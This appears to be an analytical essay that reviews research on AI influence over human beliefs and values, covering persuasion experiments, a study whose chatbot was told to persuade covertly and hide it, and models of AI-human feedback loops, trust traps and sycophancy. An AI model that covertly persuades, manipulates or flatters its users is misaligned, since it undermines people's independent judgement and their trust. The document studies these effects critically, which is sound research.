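Influence is easiest to assess in tasks with a right answer, because researchers can tell whether people's judgement got better or worse. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024, Nature Human Behaviour) reports a series of such experiments with 1,401 people. In one, 50 people looked at sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and said whether the set was, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

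An image classifier trained on these answers classified 65% of new sets as "more sad". It exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. It reproduced the bias exactly when Glickman and Sharot trained it on labels that were accurate apart from a 3-point bias, but classified every set as "more sad" when the labels were random apart from the same bias.

Fifty new participants judged more faces. After each answer, they saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. The answers they gave before seeing the classifier's also shifted, from 49.9% "more sad" at the start to 61.4% in the last of six blocks of trials. A comparison group who saw other people's answers instead showed no significant change. Participants who wrongly believed that the classifier was a person also picked up its bias, but more weakly.

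A similar experiment shows that AI influence can also make people's judgements more accurate. Glickman and Sharot asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. After working with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 percentage points, people overestimated by 2.7 points on average, up from 0.6 beforehand. After working with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally large.

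Nobody designed these algorithms or Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, to argue for anything. When Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. Before and after viewing these pictures for 1.5 seconds at a time, participants chose which of six people of different races and sexes was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose white men 32% of the time before and 38% after, while a group who looked at abstract patterns instead went from 28% to 27%. Glickman and Sharot did not test whether any of these effects lasted.

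In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Science, 2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people discuss conspiracy theories with ChatGPT. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports that belief in the theories fell by 20% on average and had not changed significantly two months later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites a later preprint by Costello and other colleagues in which language models instead persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

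### Opinions from a writing assistant

People can also pick up opinions from a system they are using for something else. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, these participants were twice as likely as people who wrote without AI to produce a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they shared the assistant's opinion.

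The survey came straight after the writing, so it cannot show how long the new opinions lasted. People may also have wanted their answers to match what they had just written. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, extended the work in Science Advances in March 2026. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists the death penalty, standardised testing in schools and voting rights for felons among the study's topics. Teng and colleagues add that attitudes shifted even when the researchers had warned people about the assistant's bias. According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), researchers still lack a detailed account of how the new ideas in an assistant's suggestions produce this effect.

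These experiments fall between deliberate persuasion and ordinary use, because the researchers chose the bias but the participants only wanted help with writing. In a Yale study in PNAS Nexus, which comes closer to ordinary use, participants read the summaries that popular chatbots produce in reply to simple questions about historical events. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that these summaries influenced readers' social and political opinions although nobody had asked the chatbots to persuade. The effect was subtle, and Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026) reports that it could occur even when the information was accurate. Similarly, the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model changed the judge's mind using only honest reports.

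The preprint *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot's framing can influence decisions without misinformation or open partisanship. In the study, 336 people decided whether to change American defence spending after talking to either a neutral chatbot or one that framed the choice in terms of particular values. The framed versions changed people's budgets significantly more than the neutral one. But framing can work by reminding people of something they already care about, so the different budgets may not reflect different values.

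### Chatbots against champion debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis that found early AI systems no more persuasive than people on average. In 2025, Salvi and colleagues reported in Nature Human Behaviour that GPT-4 could outperform ordinary online workers in debates on 30 political issues if it had personal information about the people it was addressing.

Two larger studies followed in December 2025. In the first, published in Nature, chatbots argued for a candidate in a national election. The American part had more than 2,000 participants, and about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). The second, in Science, involved nearly 77,000 British voters and more than 700 political topics, according to The Spokesman-Review. Chatbots that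 offered many facts were the most persuasive, but according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*, those that offered the most information also made the most inaccurate claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues then compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. Their preprint, first released in June 2026, reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people to persuade. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a median length of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

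| Persuader | Rise in agreement compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems under instructions to persuade | About 13 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

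The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much they wrote. They replied almost at once with nearly 300 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the systems' checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and they did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. Participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false.

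In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

### Ten months later

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 of those from the policy experiments re-rated the proposals five to ten months after their conversations (median ten). The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, but they had no obvious reason to hope for this result.

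The remaining 1.9 points are still evidence of a real change, since people who were only being polite to the researchers would have had little reason to give the same answer months later. But about 85% of the effect had gone. In Costello and colleagues' study, by contrast, belief in conspiracy theories stayed down. That study followed up sooner, after two months, which may explain some of the difference. A conspiracy theory may also be easier to refute permanently than a policy, which people will keep hearing arguments about.

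*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a preprint on a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, found that GPT-4 could weaken people's political attitudes but not strengthen them. This may be because people who already hold a firm view have little room to become firmer. Hackenburg and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why the AI systems had a smaller advantage over human persuaders among people who already agreed with a proposal.

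Knowledge may offer some protection. The AI systems' lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection* describes a University of Washington study that gave 299 Republicans and Democrats biased versions of ChatGPT. One of its tests used obscure issues, such as covenant marriage, on which many participants may have had no settled opinion to change. Labels seem to help less. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive.

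### Moral advice with and without reasons

Many people say they distrust moral advice from AI but often follow it. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) summarises a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human advisers more, but tended to shift their moral judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to moral rules rather than to the best overall consequences.

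Landes and colleagues investigated why people follow such advice. Their three studies, published in *Cognition*, used everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others. In the first study, participants read advice written by a language model, but the researchers told some of them that it came from a human philosopher. The advice was equally persuasive either way, although participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy. In the second study, participants first saw the model give either sensible or irrelevant advice, which made no difference to how persuasive they found its later advice.

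The third study varied the reasons given for a recommendation. Good reasons made it no more persuasive than no reasons, and absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. So people noticed when advice was ridiculous, but otherwise they seem to have deferred to it.

### What Teng and colleagues measured

In a preprint study, Teng and colleagues recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong, who each rated eight short scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one scenario, a manager promotes a relative who is bad at her job, and in another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scenario again. The chatbot discussed the scenario itself in four of these conversations and a neutral topic, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats,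 in the other four. Forty-seven of the participants rated all eight scenarios again 14 to 16 days later.

The researchers had told the chatbot to persuade participants and hide that it was doing so. It tried to make the participant more lenient if the rating was above 5 and stricter if the rating was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. The experiment therefore tests covert persuasion and provides little evidence about what happens when people ask an ordinary chatbot for moral advice.

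| Average immorality rating | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings rose by about 1.25 points when the chatbot argued for strictness and fell by 0.5 points when it argued for leniency. Teng and colleagues write that the effect grew over the next two weeks, but the further change was not statistically significant in either direction.

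It is harder to tell how much of the effect lasted. The chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way even without a chatbot, through regression to the mean. Someone who rates a scenario 8 may be feeling unusually severe that day, so her next rating is likely to be lower. Regression to the mean barely shows in the bottom row of the table, because that row averages high ratings, which tend to fall, with low ratings, which tend to rise.

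The main index of persuasion has the same weakness. It divides the change in each rating by the original rating. When the chatbot discussed the scenario, a change in the direction it pushed counts as positive. When the conversation was neutral, a rise counts as positive and a fall as negative. Suppose someone rates one scenario 8 and later 7, and another 3 and later 4. If the chatbot discussed both scenarios and pushed for those changes, her average score is 0.23. After a neutral conversation about pets, the same ratings give her 0.10.

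Teng and colleagues address this in a supplement, where they compare high ratings only with high ratings and low ratings only with low ones. Immediately after the conversations, ratings had still moved significantly more for the scenarios the chatbot discussed. Over the next two weeks, high ratings in the neutral condition fell significantly, while those the chatbot had already lowered stayed roughly the same. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the neutral ratings moved closer to the lowered ones. The supplement reports no matched comparison of the total change from the first rating to the last, which would show how much of the effect remained.

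The neutral conversations also do not rule out the possibility that thinking about a case for five minutes makes people's ratings less extreme, whichever way a chatbot argues. The researchers could have tested this by having the chatbot push some high ratings higher and some low ratings lower. Participants found both kinds of conversation about equally convincing and liked the chatbots equally, and the researchers infer from this that participants did not notice the persuasion. Asking participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would have been a more direct test.

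Even if the whole effect lasted, a change in these ratings would not show that participants' values had changed. The chatbot's instructions suggested raising mitigating factors, such as pressure on the wrongdoer or whether the harm could be undone. A participant who concludes that the manager's family pressed him to promote his relative could lower her rating and still disapprove of favouritism as much as before. The researchers used several questionnaires about personality and attitudes to AI, but none that measured moral values before and after the conversations.

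Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. These ratings might be expected to change if participants' values had become stricter or more lenient. Overall, the chatbot had a modest effect on the ratings straight after the conversations and no detectable effect two weeks later, although people it had pushed towards strictness recommended more punishment then than at the start. Teng and colleagues suggest that the effect was limited because the chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality and because judgements about punishment involve a separate process. Both explanations are plausible, but they fit a change in how people judged particular cases better than a change in what they value.

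### Lasting values and whole populations

To show that AI had changed people's values, researchers would need to distinguish this from a change in their beliefs about the case. They could spell out the relevant facts, so that a chatbot had fewer to fill in, and then test people on cases it never mentioned. If a conversation about the manager had made someone more tolerant of favouritism, they should also be more forgiving of a mayor who hires his cousin. The researchers would have to ask again after months rather than weeks. They would also need a comparison group, because people's moral answers vary even without AI, as Keswani and colleagues found in judgments about kidney patients. None of the experiments described here does all of this.

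The policy experiments have the same limitation. If someone's support for a new railway rises from 40 to 53 because a chatbot told them it would cost half what they thought, they may care about public money as much as before. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the number of factual claims strongly predicted persuasion, which suggests that many participants changed their beliefs in this way. This isn't proof, because a long list of claims might also impress people who don't take in any of them.

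An effect in an experiment also does not translate directly into a change in public opinion. The researchers paid people to have these conversations, and few voters would choose to spend 14 minutes discussing a policy with a chatbot. If a tenth of a country had one such conversation and 1.9 points of the effect remained months later, average support would be 0.19 points higher than otherwise. If half of the chatbots had argued the opposite side with equal success, average support would not have changed.

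Ordinary use could have a larger effect in total. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and if a few popular models lean the same way, their influence will not cancel out. The effects of repeated conversations might also add up, which Hackenburg and colleagues name as a question for future research. But a chatbot often replaces something else that would have influenced the user, such as a newspaper or an opinionated friend, and an experiment that compares a chatbot with a neutral chat doesn't account for that lost influence. Evidence about whole populations has to come from other sources, such as chat logs, which researchers have used to study whether people's ideas are becoming less diverse.

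### Which independence fails, and by how much

One good randomised experiment is enough to refute the claim that human views are causally independent of AI, and there are now many. They refute it for judgements of fact and political opinions, and for moral judgements at least in the short term. It is plausible but unproven that AI also changes lasting values.

How much an AI system influences people's views depends mostly on how recently they used it. The influence was large for Schroeder and colleagues' annotators, who had GPT-4's suggestions on their screens. Someone who had a single conversation with a persuasive chatbot ten months ago is probably almost free of its influence on that topic. Less is known about people who use the same chatbot every day, who are the people a company is most likely to ask for feedback.

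The evidence on evidential independence is more mixed. Glickman and Sharot's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of an AI system's bias can be hidden by its influence on people. An auditor who compared the face classifier with people's judgements would have found a difference of about 15 percentage points (65% against 50%) before they had worked with it, but about 4 points by the last block of trials, so most of the bias would have been hidden. In the dots experiment, the algorithm overestimated by 25 points and people overestimated by less than 3 after working with it, so an auditor who relied on their estimates would still have caught nearly all of its bias. Participants who worked with the accurate algorithm would have made better auditors than before.

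People without a right answer to check against are less able to judge whether an AI system is right. Landes and colleagues' participants gave as much weight to moral advice without reasons as to advice with good reasons, and Hackenburg and colleagues' participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The participants' agreement with the AI system is therefore poor evidence that it was right, though they might have judged better with time to look things up.

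These experiments measure what people think, not what an AI system ought to aim at, so they don't test normative independence. They do show that an aim based on people's current opinions can change when persuasion changes those opinions. If a government asked an AI system to promote whichever policies the public supported, a persuasive conversation could raise support for a policy by 13 points on the day of the survey, and most of that increase would be gone by the following year.

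## What happens when AI learns from the people it influences

When a company trains a new model on what people wrote while using the old one, any views that the old model changed enter the training data as new evidence of what people think. The new model then passes them on to more people. Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces reproduced most of this loop. The classifier exaggerated people's slight bias towards "more sad", and new participants who worked with it picked up the bias. If a developer had trained a second classifier on those participants, its training data would have contained judgements from 50 people that most of the sets of faces were sad, when exactly half were.

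Experiments that expose people to an AI system once can't show what happens when AI repeatedly influences people and learns from them, so researchers have turned to mathematical models, simulations and chat logs. In the mathematical models, whether this feedback loop ends badly depends mainly on what people can still learn from outside it.

### Evidence that comes back stronger

Qiu and colleagues model an AI adviser and its users as N agents estimating the same unknown quantity μ. At every step, each agent takes its own noisy but unbiased measurement of μ. Each agent also has a combined belief, which consists of an estimate and its precision, a measure of confidence equal to one divided by the variance. Combining independent estimates adds their precisions. For example, two equally precise thermometers that read 20 and 22 degrees give a combined estimate of 21 degrees, with twice the precision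 of either one.

The users in the model don't talk to one another. The AI adds up the beliefs of all N − 1 users, after multiplying each user's precision by a trust weight λ₁, which represents how strongly the AI learns from people's preferences. Each user adds the AI's belief to what she has measured herself, with a trust weight λ₂. If p(t) is the precision that an agent has from its own measurements by step t, the total precisions are

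q_AI(t + 1) = p(t + 1) + (N − 1)λ₁ q_user(t),

q_user(t + 1) = p(t + 1) + λ₂ q_AI(t).

Substituting the second equation into the first shows that the AI's precision returns to it two steps later, multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. Beliefs lock in if this multiplier is greater than 1.

With 100 users and both weights at 0.09, the multiplier is 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81. A piece of evidence comes back at 81% of its original strength, then at 66%, and so on, so in total it counts about 5.3 times. This makes everyone overconfident, but new measurements keep arriving and eventually bring all the beliefs to μ. With both weights at 0.11, the multiplier is 1.21. Evidence then comes back 21% stronger each time, and on its twentieth return it counts 45 times as much as the original. Early measurements outweigh everything people learn later, and beliefs settle on whatever value those measurements favoured.

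Qiu and colleagues prove that this value has no chance of being exactly μ. (They state the theorem for each agent's private estimate, which averages its own measurements and would approach μ anyway, but the proof concerns the combined belief.) The value can still be very close to μ. With 100 users and weights of 0.11, the equations imply that the AI's final estimate typically differs from μ by about 3% of the error in a single measurement, because the first 20 or so measurements from each user still affect the estimate and their errors largely cancel out.

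The confidence is more worrying than the error, because people become certain of a slightly wrong number and barely revise it in response to later measurements. The error could be large in a case the model leaves out, where the early measurements share a bias that later ones would have corrected, as when a whole generation learns a mistaken theory.

### Who could remove the echo

Double counting causes the result. Each user and the AI treat each other's views as independent evidence, although the AI's answers already reflect the user's earlier beliefs and her beliefs already reflect the AI's earlier answers.

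If users know this, they can trust the AI less. If they lower the weight they give the AI from 0.11 to 0.09, and the weight it gives them stays at 0.11, the multiplier falls to 0.99, which is just enough to prevent lock-in. But a user who distrusts the AI in general also learns less through it from the other 99 users.

She could instead subtract her own contribution from the AI's answer, but this would hardly help. Her belief is only about a hundredth of what the AI has collected, and the echoes of the other 99 users remain, so the multiplier falls only from 1.21 to about 1.20. A developer could do much more by subtracting what the AI had told each user from what that user reported back. Only the user's own measurements would be left, and the loop would stop at any level of trust. This is simple arithmetic in the model, but a real developer would need a no-AI baseline for each person.

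The multiplier also grows with the number of users, so for a million users, weights just above 0.001 would be enough for lock-in. Qiu and colleagues warn against applying the formula this way, because people give each member of a large group less weight. A reader may care less about a poll of five million people than about a talk with five friends. If the AI averaged its users' confidence instead of adding it up, the multiplier would be λ₂, and beliefs would lock in only if users trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues also mention forces outside the model that work against lock-in, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human data.

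### Simulated users and real conversations

The equations describe estimates of a number, so to study opinions, Qiu and colleagues had a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, play 100 people who each held a view on a topic from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model also played an authority that read the group's views and replied with its own. The simulated people then updated their views, and another model scored these on a scale from 0 to 1, with opposite extremes at each end. On all four topics, the group ended close to one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On one topic, the group began evenly split, with an average near 0.5, and was nearly unanimous at around 0.9 after 200 rounds.

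The simulation shows that the loop can turn a divided group into a nearly unanimous one, but it is weaker evidence of where real people would end up. The instructions described the authority to the simulated people as an expert. They also told them to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex, which rules out many moderate answers and may explain why the groups finished near the extremes. The simulated people received no new evidence from outside, and because one model played everyone, they may have drifted towards opinions the model already tended to express.

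Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over a year with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 through a website other than OpenAI's. They extracted the concepts in these conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts grouped under general ones. Their main measure of diversity is based on the size of the smallest branch that contains two randomly chosen concepts. If the tree held a million concepts and this branch always held a thousand, diversity would be 0.5. It would be 1 if every pair were unrelated and 0 if all the concepts were identical. The main analysis covers only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

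They tested whether diversity fell over time and whether the trend turned downwards when a new model version replaced an old one. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a downward turn at that moment might reflect training on newer human data.

| Test | Result on the main measure | Results on other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Trend among GPT-4 users | Fell | Mostly fell |
| Trend among GPT-3.5 Turbo users | Rose | Two others also rose significantly, while some fell |
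| Turn at three version changes | Downwards each time | Mostly downwards, but mixed for the last GPT-3.5 Turbo update |
| Heavy users after version changes | Fell, but not significantly (p = 0.07) | All fell, two of them significantly |

The rises in diversity among GPT-3.5 Turbo users don't fit the view that chatbots narrow everyone's thinking. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have learned to use the models for more purposes, or divided their work between the two. Diversity also tended to rise with use among light users, but it fell among heavy ones. Self-selection could explain part of this contrast, because people who found the chatbot unhelpful would have stopped using it.

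The changes in trend at new versions are better evidence for the hypothesis, but they don't isolate the effect of the feedback loop. A new version differs from the old one in many ways, and some of these could narrow what people ask about even if the company had trained it on no new human data. WildChat also doesn't show whether a particular update was trained on views that an earlier model had changed. The measure concerns subjects more than opinions. Two users who argue for and against the death penalty contribute the same concept, so diversity could fall while disagreement stayed the same. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and propose randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies.

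### Further behind, with the same alignment score

A feedback loop can also do harm without making anyone more confident. In the Google DeepMind paper *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model personal assistants that learn people's values and, by reflecting them back, slow people's adjustment to a changing world.

Tomašev and colleagues model three moving points in a space of possible values: the user's values V, the assistant's model of those values M, and the values E that are best adapted to current conditions. E might move because a population is ageing or an economy is becoming more industrial. At the default settings, with a single user and steady drift, E moves 0.002 per step. V moves 5% of the way towards E as the user learns from experience, and M moves 10% of the way towards V as the assistant learns from her. The assistant also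 pulls V a fraction *a* of the way towards M. Tomašev and colleagues call this fraction "alignment strength" because they assume users trust a better-aligned assistant more, but in the equations it measures the assistant's influence on the user.

Eventually all three points move at the same speed. For M to move 0.002 per step at a learning rate of 0.1, it has to be 0.002/0.1 = 0.02 behind the user. Without AI influence, the user has to be 0.002/0.05 = 0.04 behind E. If a = 0.1, the assistant pulls her back by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 per step. She then needs twice as strong a pull from E to keep moving, which means that she must be twice as far behind, at 0.08. In general, with learning rate r, adaptation w and drift d, her lag is

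d(a + r)/(rw).

The gap between her and the assistant's model is d/r, which doesn't contain a.

| AI influence (a) | User's lag behind E | Gap between user and assistant's model | User's utility (maximum 1) | Steps to adjust halfway after a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.997 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.987 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.891 | 80 |

An evaluator who measured alignment as the distance between the user's values and the assistant's model of them would get 0.02 in every row and miss the harm. The user would miss it too. In the model, people use an assistant less as this distance grows, but at 0.02 they still use it 99.8% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, since the assistant and the user fall behind together and comparing them reveals no problem. Sycophancy could make the trap worse by hiding what distance there is.

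At the default influence of 0.1, the user's lag doubles but reduces her utility by only about 1%. She loses more when influence is strong or change is sudden. The lock-in is also milder than in Qiu and colleagues' model, because a user who has fallen behind after a sudden change always catches up if conditions then stay the same. Still, if a step is a month, 80 steps is nearly seven years.

Tomašev and colleagues prove that more influence always makes things worse in this model when conditions drift steadily. This result follows from assuming that the assistant has information only about the user's past values, not about the world. A real assistant might tell her that her pension rules have changed or that her town now floods every winter, which would help her adapt faster. If it raised her rate of adaptation from 5% to 10% while pulling her back with a = 0.1, her lag would return to 0.04.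 The proof therefore applies to assistants that only repeat what people already think, and how far real assistants do this is an empirical question.

### How often to retrain

In Tomašev and colleagues' model, the obvious remedy is to make the assistant learn faster. Raising its learning rate from 0.1 to 0.5 leaves it only 0.004 behind the user and reduces her lag at influence 0.1 from 0.08 to 0.048.

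*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, each person receives one piece of private information at the start and then repeatedly averages the views of the people she listens to. Everyone eventually agrees, but the shared belief can give some people's information too much weight. For example, if a majority of 70 people start with estimates averaging 10 and a minority of 30 start with estimates averaging 0, weighting everyone's information equally gives 7. But if the majority has 80% of the influence because its members mostly listen to one another, everyone settles on 8.

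An AI system that trains on everyone's beliefs and reports back could correct this by giving more weight to minority views. But its designer doesn't know exactly who listens to whom or who relies on the AI, and a correction that suits one society may be too strong for another. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the system updates slowly enough, some range of training weights does better than no AI in every society they consider plausible. If it updates too quickly, no such range exists, because the system trains on beliefs it has just influenced. Several local systems, each trained on people who know about a particular topic, do better than no AI in every case. Replacing them with one global system makes the shared belief less accurate on at least one topic.

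The two results differ because their users have different access to the world. Tomašev and colleagues' users keep learning from E, so a faster assistant picks up something new each time it updates. Acemoglu and colleagues' users learn nothing from outside after the first step, so a faster system mainly learns back beliefs it has already influenced. Frequent retraining is therefore easier to defend for questions on which people keep getting fresh experience, such as whether a medicine makes them feel better, than for questions on which most of what they hear comes from the AI or others who use it.

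### A standard that AI cannot move

In all these models, the standard for judging the outcome is something that AI can't influence. That standard is the true quantity μ for Qiu and colleagues, the average of everyone's original information for Acemoglu and colleagues, and E for Tomašev and colleagues.

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) states this kind of assumption openly. Hardt, who helped to devise equalised odds, extends the theory of performative prediction to cases where a model's influence is strong. In one example, a platform predicts how long people will watch a video and promotes those with high predictions, which makes people watch them for longer. If s is the watch time due to the video's quality and b is the number of minutes of viewing that each predicted minute adds, then each retraining changes the platform's prediction from f to s + bf.

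Suppose two videos have s = 4 and s = 2, and b = 0.5. The predictions settle at 8 and 4, which are too high as measures of quality but in the right order. If b = 2, the predictions would grow without limit, but Hardt proves that a suitable penalty on large predictions prevents this. If the penalty divides each new prediction by 5, they settle at about 1.33 and 0.67, again in the right order. The loop can therefore preserve the information in human behaviour, even when the model's influence is larger than the stable signal.

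This depends on the influence being equally strong for both videos. If b is 0.2 for the better video and 0.7 for the worse one, the predictions settle at 5 and about 6.7, and the worse video ranks first. Hardt shows that a developer could detect the influence by comparing three successive versions of the model. If the predictions for one video were 4, 6 and 7, the second increase would be half the first, so b = 0.5 and s = 4. But the calculation assumes that quality and influence stay the same between versions. If people's tastes changed for some other reason, the developer could mistake that change for influence.

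If s is zero, each prediction is just b times the last one. Retraining then preserves whatever ranking the platform started with, and the data contain nothing that could correct it. Some values might be like this, for example if people had no view about digital copies of dead relatives until a chatbot gave them one. AI seems unlikely to have much effect on others, such as the view that pain is bad. Hardt's theorem doesn't identify which values have a stable part, and we can detect one from three successive models only if his equation describes how people respond.

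Qiu and colleagues' result changes more if there is no μ. Beliefs would still converge and become harder to revise, but there would be no true value to compare them with. Qiu and colleagues say that people might then converge on harmful beliefs such as racism, though their equations don't represent harm. The outcome would still be arbitrary. If the multiplier is above 1, different early accidents would lead people to a different shared value, and they would be just as certain of it. Someone can object to this arbitrariness without knowing which value is correct.

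In one version of Tomašev and colleagues' model, people partly determine E because institutions adapt to what the population values. Suppose that institutions close 5% of the gap between E and people's average values at each step. Without AI influence, E then moves at half the speed that outside conditions alone would produce. With influence at 0.1, it moves at a third of that speed. The user's lag at influence 0.1 falls from 0.08 to about 0.027 because E is moving more slowly. She looks better off by that measure, but Tomašev and colleagues call the result "double stagnation". They can still call it stagnation because outside conditions continue to push E. If only people's own values moved E, the lag would shrink to zero wherever people ended up, and the model would count any outcome as a success.

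They also acknowledge that treating E as the right direction is an assumption. If society were drifting towards weaker protection of human rights, an assistant that kept its user 0.08 behind would benefit her, and perhaps everyone else. The equations are the same in both cases, so showing that the lag is harmful requires a separate argument.

### Clean text from influenced people

Developers already worry about a related loop called model collapse, in which models deteriorate because they train on text that other models wrote. Suppose that one text in 1,000 expresses some unusual idea. A random sample of 1,000 texts misses the idea about 37% of the time, and a model trained only on that sample might never express it. If it never does, later models trained on its output can't recover the idea. The usual remedies are to keep text from before modern AI, filter out synthetic text and pay people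 to write more. Hardt's analysis supports earlier findings that real data can keep training stable when it is mixed with generated text.

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, argue that these remedies don't address the loop in which AI influences people and then learns from what they write. Suppose a woman discusses rent control with a chatbot, comes to agree with it, and writes to her newspaper in her own words. A perfect filter for AI-generated text would keep her letter because she wrote it. It would also keep letters from a hundred others who had the same conversation, and the next model would learn from them as if each writer had reached the view independently. Filtering catches work that paid annotators hand to a chatbot, but it doesn't check how people came to believe what they write themselves.

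Text written before chatbots existed provides evidence of what people thought at the time, independent of chatbots' influence. But it can't establish what people would think today without AI, because views on rent control could have changed between 2015 and 2026 in response to rising rents as well as to AI. Old text also contains little or nothing about questions that have arisen since. A developer who trained a model to match it would be choosing the values of an earlier period, much as a system that optimises Bob's initial reward holds him to the views he started with.

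People paid to write new text without AI help still bring their existing opinions, which AI may already have influenced. How much this matters is uncertain. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno concede that most studies of people's reliance on chatbots measure willingness or self-reported use, not what people do when a decision matters. They cite experiments in which AI help made individual stories better but more similar to one another, and point out that nobody has studied what happens when such stories are used to train the next model.

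Influence also fades, as Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up showed, so a developer could get some views that are more independent of AI by asking people who had not discussed a subject with a chatbot for a year. This would work less well if those people had talked to others who were using chatbots during that time. It would also exclude the heaviest users, whose views the developer may most want to know.

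## Which kind of independence values need

Parents, schools, markets, newspapers and tools shaped people's values long before AI existed. Anyone who worries about AI influence therefore has to answer the objection that nobody's values were ever independent, so there was no independence for AI to remove.

Economists once debated a similar problem. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that if producers create the wants their products satisfy, satisfying those wants doesn't show that the products were worth making. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that people learn almost all their wants from others. Nobody would want to read novels if nobody had written any, but that doesn't make literature worthless. Hayek added that each producer is only one influence among many, so no single producer determines what people want.

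Hayek was right that a want can come from outside a person and still matter, so values don't need to be causally independent of everything. Galbraith's point still holds in a narrower form, which is that wants created by an industry are a poor basis for judging that industry. A cook can rely on an oven thermometer that a factory calibrated, but not on one that the oven can reset. Similarly, the values a woman learned from her parents may make her a poor judge of them, but need not stop her from judging a chatbot fairly.

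### Scanners and smart glasses

Some philosophers of technology would say that even this narrower independence is hard to find, because people's values are partly a product of the tools they judge. In *Materializing Morality*, Verbeek (2006) develops the idea of technological mediation, in which a tool affects both how people act and how they perceive the world. His best-known example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. A scan shows the fetus as separate from its mother and may reveal an abnormality while there is still time for an abortion. Parents who would once have waited for the birth now have a decision to make, and they are responsible for it even if they do nothing.

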